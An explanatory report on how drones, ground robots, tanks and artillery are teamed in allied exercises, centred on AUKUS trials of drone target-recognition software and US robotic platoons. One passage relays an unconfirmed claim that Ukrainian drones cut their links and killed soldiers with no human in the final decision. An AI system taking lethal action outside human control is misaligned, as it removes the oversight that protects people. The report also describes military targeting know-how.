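# Human-machine teaming with drones, tanks and artillery in coalition exercises

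## What is being teamed with what, and why do allies practise it together?

In military use, human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and machines that act partly on their own. In land warfare the machines are mostly drones (uncrewed aircraft) and ground robots (uncrewed ground vehicles, or UGVs), while the people sit in tanks, self-propelled guns and headquarters. The United States Army has tested such combinations since 2020 in the Project Convergence experiments, which British and Australian troops joined in 2022. Australia, Britain and the United States also run their own trials under AUKUS, their defence partnership, and NATO armies have begun to use drones and ground robots in exercises near the Russian border.

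### The equipment

A soldier can launch a small drone by hand to see behind the next hill. Army Recognition's *US Army trains Abrams M1A2 tank crews for coordinated battlefield missions* lists one such model with a radio range of 10 km and a flight time of 35 minutes. The video link often limits the range further. Robert Tollast notes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, that high-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another machine relays the signal. Wind, rain, fog and jamming all hamper small drones. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which are attack drones that a pilot steers through live video, also carry too little explosive for many targets.

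Ground robots are slow, but they can carry heavy loads without risking a crew. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which draws on visits to Ukrainian units in 2025, puts their speed at 12 to 15 km/h. At that speed, a driver can cope with a two-second video delay, which would probably crash an FPV drone, and can therefore drive the robot from well behind the front. Ukraine uses ground robots mainly to bring supplies forward and the wounded back. They carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to the defence minister's count, reported in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

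A tank has a heavy gun and thick armour, but its crew has a poor view out. Sources disagree about how well tanks survive among drones. According to RUSI, suitably modified armour can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable, and one Ukrainian platoon had kept four captured tanks running for over a year while taking two to 12 hits per operation. A Ukrainian tank commander interviewed by Reuters keeps his T-72 under netting, uses it as a static gun and thinks such weapons are becoming irrelevant. Both accounts can be true, because RUSI deliberately studied unusually successful units.

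Self-propelled artillery is a howitzer or gun on its own vehicle, and it normally fires at targets its crew cannot see. The Swedish-built Archer reaches 50 km with extended-range ammunition, double the 25 km of the older British AS90, according to DE&S, the British defence ministry's procurement arm. Such guns are meant to survive by "shoot and scoot", firing and then driving off before the enemy can fire back. Archer can engage a target and disengage in under 20 seconds, according to a British Army figure reported by Forces News. Ukrainian gunners mostly dig single guns into tree lines under mesh screens instead, check the sky for drones, and rarely fire more than 10 rounds at a time. Their shells still work when fog or jamming stops drones.

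A gun crew with a 50 km range depends on others to see its targets. A drone can supply the target's position and then show where the shells land. A tank crew needs to see what is closer by. Modern War Institute's *Steel and Silicon* describes a platoon leader cresting a ridge who knows only what the tank's own optics show. Simon's *Employment of sUAS* (2025) recounts how instructors at the US Army's Armor School ride with students and launch small drones from the turret, so that the student in command can check the enemy's position during the attack. If something is waiting behind the ridge, a cheap drone encounters it before the tank does. This works only while the drone's link is maintained, and the drone has to share its airspace with helicopters and the army's own shells.

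### How much the machines do on their own

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function without step-by-step human direction, so a vehicle can be autonomous in some functions but not in others. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) covered the African Lion exercise in Morocco, where an operator picked a destination on a laptop and a ground robot called ULTRA found its own way there around obstacles. A person fired the robot's machine gun by remote control.

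Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- Under remote control, a person steers the machine throughout, as an FPV pilot does.
- In route-following, the machine travels a path that a person set beforehand. Drone light shows work this way, however coordinated they look.
- In autonomous search, software decides where to look and marks possible targets in the camera picture, and a person confirms or rejects them. The marking is called aided target recognition.
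- In autonomous target selection, the software picks the target and attacks it without further approval. US policy draws its main line here. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Pentagon's definitions rest on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets and not on how advanced the technology is.

Some systems fall in between. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described one to Breaking Defense (2025) in which a person selects the target and the software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. But an experienced Ukrainian drone commander told RUSI that his pilots would never use a target lock while they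 still had a video feed, because it makes them much less effective against most targets. The most likely explanation is that the software helps when jamming has cut the link to the drone, but performs worse than a pilot who can still see.

In allied exercises, published accounts mostly describe remote control, vehicles that drive or fly themselves between points, and recognition software whose suggestions a person checks. That is also roughly the state of things at the front. Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, call target recognition and navigation aids routine in Ukraine and write that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. (Later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to square with this.)

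Drones at the fully autonomous end of the scale may already have been used in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

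The word "swarm" also needs care, because it suggests aircraft that share information and divide a task among themselves. Tollast writes that current technology is better described as a single operator with multiple platforms, and that even this has not been used on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Using one operator for several drones is attractive because attacks now require so many people. Bondar and Mande count three to six, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, for one FPV drone to hit one target. According to Tollast, one person can now direct as many as 100 drones, whereas a 2007 study predicted a limit of five vehicles.

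### The kill chain

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of a strike. For example, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle. Someone works out whether it is hostile and exactly where it is. A commander decides whether to strike it and with which weapon. For artillery, the order is a fire mission, which gives the gun crew the target, its location, the ammunition and the timing. The crew fires, and a drone or an observer checks the result. If the target is still there, the chain starts again.

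Software can shorten the time spent finding and sorting targets and passing messages. In one African Lion drill, staff in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, worked on a data platform from the company Palantir, and a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike. A US officer told CBS News that the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. This is one officer's account of one drill, and the earlier time is a guess. Such figures are also hard to compare with one another. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020) reports that, before Project Convergence 2020, planners wanted to pass data from satellites and a large Gray Eagle drone to a howitzer and fire it in under 20 seconds, but that figure was a goal and covers a different part of the process.

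### Kinds of exercise

The type of exercise determines what it can prove. In a technical trial, scientists and engineers test whether particular components work, under conditions they largely control. In one such trial in South Australia in late 2023, AUKUS scientists ran ground robots amid heavy electronic interference to find and fix weaknesses, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). In another, at Upavon airfield in England in April 2023, the partners put jointly developed AI on their drones and ground robots for a surveillance mission, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) lists British tanks and a hired self-propelled gun among the vehicles at Upavon.

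A live-fire demonstration, such as the 2020 howitzer test, uses real ammunition on a range, usually against a target whose position the organisers know. Success shows that the links between sensor and gun can work after preparation, but it is weak evidence that they would work against a moving enemy who is jamming them.

In command-post exercises, headquarters staffs handle reports and orders on their real computers, while the units they command are simulated. This is a cheap way to find out whether two armies' software or procedures match, but it doesn't test whether robots get stuck in ditches or radios lose signal behind hills.

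The hardest test is free play against an opposing force, meaning troops who act as the enemy and follow their own plan. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* that a US division fought an opposing force in the California desert in July 2026, in an event with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies and concepts. A fight between two forces is not necessarily free play, since organisers can hold both sides to a script. Large events also tend to mix types of test, so an announcement that a system "took part" may refer to any of them.

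### Why allies do this together

The war in Ukraine is the most urgent reason for allies to practise together. Drones caused less than 10% of casualties there in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French research institute's report cited by Reuters. Tanks have become a much rarer sight. Ukrainian reconnaissance found 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Some Ukrainian units have nonetheless gone back to attacking with drones, robots, artillery and tanks in combination. Their officers told RUSI that successful attacks of this kind result in losses of about 5% in good terrain and 10% in bad, compared with up to 50% for unsuccessful assaults without these methods. This comparison favours the combined method because it sets successes against failures. RUSI also cautions NATO against simply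 copying units that are holding a long defensive line with whatever they have left.

Armies have their own interest in whether tanks are still useful. One US armoured brigade added attack drones to its companies partly to show that armoured forces "are not obsolete", according to the U.S. Army's *Innovation is a mindset*. Rob Lee, an analyst quoted by Reuters, also thinks it is too soon to write tanks off, though he thinks their role is diminished for now.

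The American aim is for robots to make first contact, the moment a force discovers the enemy, often by driving onto a mine or into an ambush. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told soldiers in 2023, as Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023) reported. He repeated the aim in 2025. By October 2026 it had become an order to create autonomous units across armour, artillery and other branches, and to speed up the fielding of crewed-uncrewed teams by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. NATO officers reason similarly. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command described to Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, a strip in front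 of the troops where machines take the risk and people stay out.

Allies practise together because they expect to fight together, and because one nation's drone may be the only sensor near a target that only another nation's gun can reach. The first Project Convergence, in 2020, involved the US Army alone. Its organisers then widened it because the army "will never fight alone", as Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Murch (2024) in *Transforming DOD*. In 2022 the British Army brought over 450 soldiers and 20 scientists and engineers, and Australia brought 110 soldiers, according to Breaking Defense's *How Project Convergence is informing British, Australian military modernization* (2022). The ambition goes further on NATO's eastern flank, where Gent wants sensors in one country to trigger weapons in another. Connecting them will not remove one hurdle he names, which is that NATO members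 differ on what they permit an autonomous sensor to set off. Exercises give allies a chance to find such differences before a war.

The table lists the main events.

| Date | Event and place | Nations | What was teamed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2020 | Project Convergence 2020, Yuma, Arizona | US | Satellites, Gray Eagle drone and howitzers | U.S. Army |
| Autumn 2022 | Project Convergence 2022, Fort Irwin and other US sites | US, UK, Australia | Drones, robotic vehicles and a shared network | Breaking Defense |
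| April 2023 | AUKUS AI trial, Upavon, England | Australia, UK, US | Drones and ground robots, with tanks and a self-propelled gun present | Breaking Defense |
| Late 2023 | AUKUS TORVICE trial, Cultana, South Australia | Australia, UK, US | Ground robots and their sensors | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command |
| Feb–March 2024 | Project Convergence Capstone 4, California | US, UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Japan | Infantry, ground robots, small drones and linked weapons | Murch |
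| Sept 2025 | NATO Task Force X pilot, Lithuania | German forces | Ground robots and anti-drone systems with troops | Ruitenberg |
| Spring 2026 | African Lion, Morocco | US and 30 partner nations | Armed ground robot, drones, infantry and artillery | CBS News |
| May 2026 | Crystal Arrow, Sēlija, Latvia | Latvian troops, under a NATO initiative | Ground robots with troops | Ruitenberg |
| July 2026 | Project Convergence Capstone 6, Fort Irwin, California | US, UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand | A US division, allied troops, small drones and a new command network | Borgeson |

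## What did the AUKUS trials with tanks and a self-propelled gun test?

The AUKUS trials mainly tested whether three countries could build, update and share the software that recognises military vehicles in drone footage. A tank and a self-propelled gun were present at the first trial, in April 2023, but none of the three governments reported that either vehicle attacked anything or fired. They were most likely there for the drones to find.

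### Upavon, April 2023

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, organised the trial at Upavon in Wiltshire. More than 70 soldiers, officials and contractors took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that an Australian government delegation came to watch on 28 April.

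Britain supplied the Ghost, a fixed-wing drone from Blue Bear, and Australia supplied the CT220 from Boeing and Insitu. The ministry named no American aircraft, although the US Air Force's research laboratory and the US Army's ground vehicle centre both took part. The ground vehicles were the Challenger 2 tank, the Warrior armoured infantry vehicle, the Viking ground robot, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and the OT-90, an infantry carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The ministry did not say how many of each type took part, so the size of the swarm is unknown.

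The drones had to detect and track military targets in real time, which covers the finding and identifying steps of the kill chain. Nobody described a commander deciding on a strike, a fire mission going to the Abbot or a tank changing its route because of what a drone had seen.

The ministry claimed that the teams were the first in the world to retrain recognition models while the drones were in flight, and that the three nations were the first to exchange models with one another.

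### What the tank and the gun were there for

The official accounts don't support the idea that tank crews and gunners fought alongside a drone swarm, though press reports could easily give that impression. The ministry wrote that the trial used its air and ground vehicles "to test target identification capability", which could mean that a vehicle carried a camera or that it was a target for one. Journalists interpreted the trial in different ways. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* described all the vehicles, including the tanks and the gun, as "tasked with testing" target identification. Savage, in *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*, wrote that the teams developed models "for the platforms", just after a list that begins with the Challenger 2. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* credited both the ground vehicles and the aircraft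 with spotting and tracking enemy targets.

The choice of vehicles suggests that they were there as targets for the drones' software to recognise. The British Army retired its last Abbots in 1995, according to The War Zone. A test of the link between a drone and a working artillery battery would be unlikely to use such an old gun hired from a contractor, but an Abbot can still show a camera what a tracked vehicle with a turret and a long barrel looks like. The OT-90 is a Czechoslovak derivative of the Soviet BMP-1, so it can stand in for vehicles that a NATO army might meet as an enemy. Parking it near a Warrior would also show whether the software could tell the two apart. The UK Ministry of Defence mentioned only the nations' drones when it described where the models ran.

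The tank and the gun probably served, at least in part, as objects to recognise. This inference is weaker for the Viking, which may have been a target, a camera carrier or both, because teams in an earlier British-American experiment, in November 2022, collected images from ground robots as well as drones. The Challenger or Warrior crews may also have received the drones' reports on a screen. The governments did not clarify any of this. They also did not say whether the vehicles moved or were hidden, which matters more for judging the software because a tank on open grass is much easier to find than one under trees and netting.

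### From a photograph to an ally's drone

A recognition model is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one, people first label pictures by drawing a box around each vehicle and entering what it is. In training, a computer runs the model on the labelled pictures, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training.

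In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, West, Keene and colleagues identify the weakness of this method. It assumes that the training pictures are representative of what the machine will encounter, and in military use they rarely are.

Once the model is good enough, engineers load its weights onto a computer aboard the drone. The model draws boxes around objects in the camera's frames and gives each box a label, such as "tank", and a score for how well the object matches that label. Someone has to choose the minimum score for the software to show a box. Raising the minimum reduces false alarms but hides more real vehicles.

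Now suppose that a self-propelled gun turns up which the model has never met. The software may miss it altogether or, since the gun has tracks and a turret, label it a tank. Dstl has not published its exact procedure for such a case, but an update of this kind has to go through roughly these steps:

1. A drone photographs the new vehicle and sends the pictures to the ground.
2. A person labels them.
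3. Engineers resume training from the existing weights. They mix in older pictures, because a model trained only on the new vehicle can get worse at recognising the others.
4. They test the new version on pictures that it has not yet processed.
5. They radio the new weights, or just the part that changed, to the drone, where the new version replaces the old one.
6. They pass the same file to an ally. The ally's drone needs a computer and software that can run it, and a camera whose pictures resemble those used in training.

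The British Army says that AI needs thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects on a battlefield, but a model that is already good at recognising objects in general can learn one more vehicle type from far fewer. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used only eight or 24 real photographs of each of 15 military vehicle types, including three self-propelled howitzers. They tuned an image generator for each type on those photographs, generated 150 artificial pictures per type, and trained the detector on the real and artificial pictures together. With eight real photographs per type, this improved the detector's score by up to 8.0%. However, the training and test photographs all came from the web, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognise a howitzer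 under trees in the rain.

Retraining can also be quick. Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, a paper from Google Research, left a large detector unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct it. The large detector proposes candidates, a program picks out the doubtful ones, and a user marks each as right or wrong. Training the add-on then takes about a minute on an ordinary processor, while competing methods typically need hours and special chips. With 30 marked examples, average precision on two sets of aerial and satellite images rose from around 30% to over 53%. (Average precision combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.)

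The same experiments show why nobody should skip step 4. When the large detector found no candidates, as happened with airports and train stations, the user had nothing to mark and the method failed. In one of the image sets, the score for tennis courts fell from 0.77 to 0.01 after the update. If an army sent out an update like that without testing it, its drones would barely recognise something they had recognised well an hour earlier.

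The AUKUS governments have not said which method they used, but they have said a little about how to share a model. An ally who receives a file of weights cannot tell by inspecting it which pictures the model was trained on. Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations* reports that the British and American teams therefore provided "model cards", short descriptions of each model's strengths and weaknesses, to warn users of the risk of applying it outside its intended purpose. The US Air Force reported that the cards came from the British side and, in an earlier joint demonstration, were meant to help a commander choose among models.

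### What "retrained in flight" can and cannot mean

The phrase may mean only that the drone stays in the air while people on the ground retrain the model and then transmit the new version, though it sounds as if the drone itself learns as it flies.

In November 2022, a few months before the Upavon trial, 30 British and American specialists took a jointly developed set of AI tools to Project Convergence in California. Four weeks later, some of them tried the tools on a swarm of British drones over Salisbury Plain. According to Dstl, they retrained the models "at the ground station" and updated them in flight. The US Air Force gave the same account.

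For Upavon, the Australian department wrote of "live retraining at the edge of models in flight". In computing, "the edge" means close to where the data arise, so the retraining could have happened on the drone itself or on a portable computer beside the runway. The British and American teams had brought portable computers of that kind to California. Dstl, the US Air Force's laboratory, Blue Bear and the consultancy Frazer-Nash took part on both occasions, so they probably used much the same arrangement at Upavon.

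If so, the claim of a world first is puzzling. Dstl had called the December flight "a first for the UK", and the US Air Force had already updated recognition software in flight on a U-2 spy plane, according to The War Zone. The ministry may have meant that three nations had never done it together, or the Upavon team may have done something more demanding that it did not describe. The exchange of models among the three countries' teams is easier to accept as new.

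A person has to identify an unfamiliar gun in the pictures, or at least confirm what it is, before the drones can be retrained to recognise it. "Retrained in flight" therefore cannot mean that a drone worked out by itself that an unknown vehicle was an enemy gun and taught the rest of the swarm. The phrase also does not specify how long the update took, or whether the organisers knew in advance which new vehicle would appear. A team that has already collected and labelled the pictures can deliver an update far sooner than one that starts when the vehicle appears.

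West and colleagues call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". They want armies to aim for updates between engagements, such as retraining a drone's model overnight to recognise a new enemy uniform. They cite a case from 2022 in which Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused Ukrainian drones' recognition software. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the model on new pictures and sent out a fix within days.

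The mid-flight update at Upavon involved only a few drones, with specialists standing next to them. Doing the same for a whole army is mostly a problem of staff and authority. West and colleagues propose a system that can produce, check and distribute an update within 24 to 72 hours. They write that the Australian forces have no unit to do this, no uniformed specialists for it and no quick way to approve a software change in the field. By then, Australia had taken part for several years in trials where scientists and contractors did this work.

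### Project Convergence 2024 adds a simulated strike

The three countries continued their work under the name Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). After the TORVICE trial of ground robots in late 2023, they took their drones to Project Convergence Capstone 4 in California in early 2024. That trial went beyond finding targets, as the drones let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" them on the ground, according to Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

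According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), a team on the ground worked on models to detect targets "for simulated strike". Shephard Media's headline, *AUKUS nations test AI-enabled UAV that destroys ground targets*, gives the mistaken impression that the drone actually destroyed targets.

GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes how a British RedKite drone searched for the opposing force and adjusted its search as data came in. A second drone took high-resolution pictures to confirm what the first had found. An add-on to a military map application sent the results to a headquarters. There, a person with the title "AI officer" checked them and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out the simulated strike.

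Unlike Upavon, this run included a decision to strike and a simulated weapon, itself a drone. It also split the task between two countries, with a British aircraft finding the target and an Australian one "hitting" it. Tanks and a self-propelled gun had made Upavon look like an exercise in armoured warfare, but none of these accounts describes such a vehicle taking part in this sequence.

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, told GPS World that each nation had previously trained its own models on its own data for its own machines, and that the three could now combine datasets, models and platforms freely. In the Australian account, Sablon said a practical gain was that training no longer relied only on American operational data. That should help if the allies fight in places or against vehicles that American cameras have rarely filmed. But a British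 model that runs without errors on an Australian drone can still recognise less than it did at home, because the camera, flying height or landscape is different. Sablon's statement covers only compatibility, and nobody published a comparison of how well the models performed before and after they changed aircraft.

Dstl said that the technology had improved significantly since April 2023 and that AI had reduced the time needed to identify targets, but it gave no figures for either claim. It also called the trial the first use of autonomy and AI sensing "in a real-time military environment", which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's earlier statement that the drones at Upavon had tracked military targets in real time.

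### Six drones over Salisbury Plain

In July 2025 the partners used the technology on air, land and sea vehicles at Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, they had to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, again with simulated strikes but this time under the direction of a military headquarters.

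The Army Warfighting Experiment returned to Salisbury Plain in March 2026 and put soldiers in charge of the drones. The first two of its three weeks were for planning and preparation, and in the third the three nations took turns flying missions, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026).

The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that an operator launched up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises, after assigning them an area and a type of mission. The drones flew to the area, the swarming software split it among them, and each drone scanned its share and sent pictures back to the operator's device. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called it "a pretty simple AI software". This is closer to a real swarm than one pilot flying several aircraft by hand, because the software divides the work, but people still choose where to search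 and check what the drones find.

The targets were in woodland and it rained almost continuously, so conditions were harder than at an airfield in good weather. Soldiers and engineers improved the models through repeated rounds in which the software identified an object and a person confirmed it. Each confirmation added a labelled picture from the place where the drones had to work. Better results at the end of the week would therefore not show that the models had improved in general, because they might only have become better at recognising those vehicles in that wood.

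The main novelty was how the nations shared what their drones had found. A British swarm sent its information to a British server, which passed it on to an American server and an Australian one. Each country kept its own system and needed a common format only for exchanges between servers. The British Army described the sharing as instant, while the Australian department more carefully called it "near real-time". Neither published a delay in seconds. The nations flew in turns, and the experiment tested whether their three swarms could share information. The accounts do not describe a single swarm made up of all three countries' aircraft. At Project Convergence in 2024, by contrast, several drones from each nation had flown in the same airspace.

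The armies also pooled the images they use to train their models. The software relies on people to supply these images, and a drone pilot from the Irish Guards, a British regiment, called entering pictures of battlefield items "a mammoth task". Pooling spares each army from photographing and labelling the same vehicles, but if one country mislabels a vehicle, the error ends up in every country's models. The three countries also worked on agreed rules for what a swarm may do.

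In 2027 the British Army plans to combine real drones with computer-generated ones to simulate a swarm of the size that might fight in a war. Such a swarm would evidently have far more than six aircraft.

### The results that nobody published

The governments have published a fair amount about what took part in the trials and what the teams did at least once. The teams retrained models, exchanged them, ran them on one another's drones, passed data between national servers and completed a simulated strike. These are real engineering achievements, and it is reasonable for the first trials of a new system to test only whether the parts work together.

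The AUKUS partners have not published how well the drones recognised targets. The official accounts of Upavon, Project Convergence and the 2026 experiment contain no detection rate, meaning the share of real targets that the software found, and no false-alarm rate. An outsider would need both to judge the software, because it could achieve a high detection rate by labelling many other objects as tanks. The accounts also omit how many vehicles there were to find, how many pictures retraining took and how much retraining improved the model.

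Such figures probably exist. The teams at Upavon applied what the UK Ministry of Defence called "test and evaluation processes", and the 2026 experiment ended with assessed missions that examined both the operators and the limits of the technology. Armies have good reasons to keep the figures secret, since an enemy who knows which vehicles a model misses knows what to imitate. Those reasons would apply whether the results were good or bad, so the lack of published figures doesn't indicate how well the technology performed.

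By July 2026, Dstl had turned part of the trial technology into ANVIL, a rugged system that lets soldiers adapt the recognition software to new targets within 24 hours, according to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. Three Army units are receiving it to gain experience. The advertised time is much longer than the mid-flight retraining at Upavon took, so the trial may not show how quickly soldiers could retrain the software themselves.

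A larger British test swarm of eight drones, which also builds on the AUKUS work, had completed eight weeks of Army experiments by September 2026. Dstl reported that in the trials that led to this swarm, two industry teams, one of them Blue Bear, flew competing designs so the Army could judge whether they could complete representative battlefield tasks. Dstl did not publish the Army's verdict on either design.

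## How do drones and ground robots work with tanks?

The AUKUS drones looked for tanks. In US armoured brigades, drones also look for targets on behalf of tank crews. Usually somebody outside the tank flies the drone, and the crew hears a radio report or sees a symbol on a digital map. Ground robots have worked mainly with infantry and engineers, whose robots clear mines so tanks can get through.

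### A tank company's attack

US units organise their drones in different ways, so any description of a typical attack has to draw on several units. A US tank company has 14 tanks, in three platoons of four plus two for the company commander and deputy. Suppose it has to attack a village with the support of a drone team.

The drone team sets off before the tanks. In June 2026, an armoured brigade training in the Californian desert used Infantry Squad Vehicles, which are light, open trucks, to quickly reach good launching positions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s heavy units face counter-drone capability gaps* (2026). The soldiers stop, put up an antenna and launch a reconnaissance drone, then stay there with their screens while the tanks wait in cover.

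A tank platoon leader tells the drone operator what to look for. Students at the US Army's Armor School do this directly by radio. Simon notes that in the past such a drone was more often available only to a company or larger unit.

If the operator finds three enemy tanks behind a line of trees, the quickest way to report them is by radio. Someone can also enter the position in the digital map, so that it appears on other crews' screens. The map reaches more people than a radio call, but only after somebody has entered the sighting. Williams's *Black Jack brigade drives Transforming in Contact at NTC rotation 26-02* (2025) describes a brigade that trained in late 2025 with a new map system in its vehicles and a map application on phones and laptops. In the Spring 2026 issue of ARMOR, the US tank branch's journal, three officers who observe exercises in Germany write that staffs often copy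 data by hand between systems that don't connect. This takes time and leads to mistakes.

If the drone's controller is inside the tank, the platoon leader can watch the video too. In a model scenario in Simon's article, the loader, whose main job is to feed shells into the gun, puts a small drone on the turret, launches it without climbing out of the hatch and flies it a few kilometres ahead. The platoon leader leans over the loader's shoulder and sees three tanks on the screen.

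In the scenario, the enemy has chosen the most dangerous of the options the commander had prepared for, so she changes the direction of the attack, brings her tanks into line and assaults. She could also have called for artillery, smoke to hide her approach, or a drone strike.

A drone's report helps a tank crew know where to look, which slope to stay behind and which ammunition to load. The few seconds this saves may decide a fight between two tanks that could each destroy the other. The crew normally fires at what it can see, so the gunner still has to find the enemy vehicle in the sight, and the commander still has to be satisfied that it is hostile.

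As the platoon attacks, the loader presses a button and the drone follows the tanks by itself, filming.

### Drones that watch and drones that strike

Reconnaissance drones send back pictures and then return, while strike drones are weapons, and many of those in armoured brigades fly only once. In July 2025, an armoured brigade in Germany was testing single-use FPV drones that each carried one munition, according to Sutherland's *FPV Drone Training in Germany Continues drumbeat of the Army's Transformation Initiative* (2025). A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle until its operator chooses a target, then dives into it.

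The brigade in Williams's account used Ghost X and C100 drones for reconnaissance and two smaller models for looking at what was nearby. Larger Malloy drones brought supplies. The brigade also had the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, for strikes behind enemy lines.

Reconnaissance and strike drones work best in pairs. A one-way drone stops sending video when it hits or misses its target, so another drone has to stay overhead to show whether the target is out of action.

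A drone's job depends on more than its model. Williams lists an FPV drone among those for close-range observation, and Armor School instructors hang smoke canisters from small drones to screen the students' tanks. For the chain of command, the important difference is that a strike drone's operator needs permission to attack. Bonnema, Hatfield and Sturm, three officers of an armoured brigade, write in ARMOR that the US Army still lacks clear rules on which level of command can approve such strikes.

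Strike drones mostly belong to people outside the tanks. When the same brigade trained in Germany in May 2025, the third squad in each of its infantry platoons was a drone team with anti-tank weapons, the brigade's then commander told Defense One in *3rd ID experiments with new tank formations at Germany training rotation*. Each infantry battalion also had four FPV attack teams, which the battalion commander positioned. With this arrangement, a commander can hit enemy vehicles before the tanks are close enough to fire, but tank crews have to ask someone else for the strike.

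Bonnema and his co-authors have turned this order of events into a theory. Drones and long-range weapons first find the enemy's key positions and wear them down, so that the defenders can no longer help one another. Then the tanks attack through the gap. Finally the brigade restocks its drones, sends them forward and starts again. Bonnema and his colleagues call this a mental model rather than a checklist, and they expect enemies to respond with jamming and deception. The plan depends heavily on its opening phase, because tanks that attack before those positions have been worn down face much the same defences as before.

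### A robotics platoon with three lines

The US Army set up its first platoon of this kind in September 2023, in an experimental infantry company in Georgia. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe how its 18 soldiers divided up the work:

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | None of its own in the trials; two light trucks |
| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, a drone that drops munitions, and loitering munitions |
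| Ground section | 9 | Three ORIGIN vehicles, two robot dogs and two small drones |

ORIGIN is an experimental ground robot built on a load carrier, usually with a machine gun on top. Each one needs two soldiers, an operator and a team leader who also fires the gun. Two of the three ORIGIN teams have a third soldier who steers a robot dog, used to look inside buildings and other places the soldiers can't see into. Including the sergeant in charge, nine people run five ground robots.

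The platoon forms three lines, with drones nearest the enemy, ground robots next and troops last. The drone operators stay behind the troops for protection.

In an attack, the reconnaissance drone searches the route and the armed drones strike some of the targets it finds. The ORIGINs then drive forward and fire at the objective, much as a machine-gun team would, to keep the defenders' heads down while the infantry closes in. Defenders who shoot at the robots give away their positions without hitting a soldier.

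The platoon tried this at Project Convergence Capstone 4 in 2024, attached first to one unit and then to another, against the resident opposing force of the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. According to Young and Winstead, its air section destroyed entire platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier had fired, and the ground robots drew fire away from the troops. They give no numbers for either claim. Their account of what went wrong is more specific:

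- Tempo was hard to control. Soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots had made contact, which defeated the purpose of sending the robots first.
- The ground robots' radio range was short. A drone that relayed the signal let them go further, and the authors want an extra drone for that job alone.
- Power needed planning, since a robot with a flat battery at the decisive moment is useless.
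- The air section had to stop to launch its drones, although it could drive on while controlling them.

Soldiers could operate all of the equipment after a week and fix faults after about two weeks. Coordinating three lines that move at different speeds was evidently harder than steering any one machine.

All 18 soldiers in this platoon were infantrymen, and it is proposed for infantry battalions, although one of the two units it supported in 2024 was a cavalry squadron. The idea of three lines should also apply to tanks, as should the problem with tempo. That problem might even be worse with tanks, because a tank can hit targets a few kilometres away, so its crew could spoil the robots' first contact from much further back. Relay drones would also matter more, since tank units spread out over more ground.

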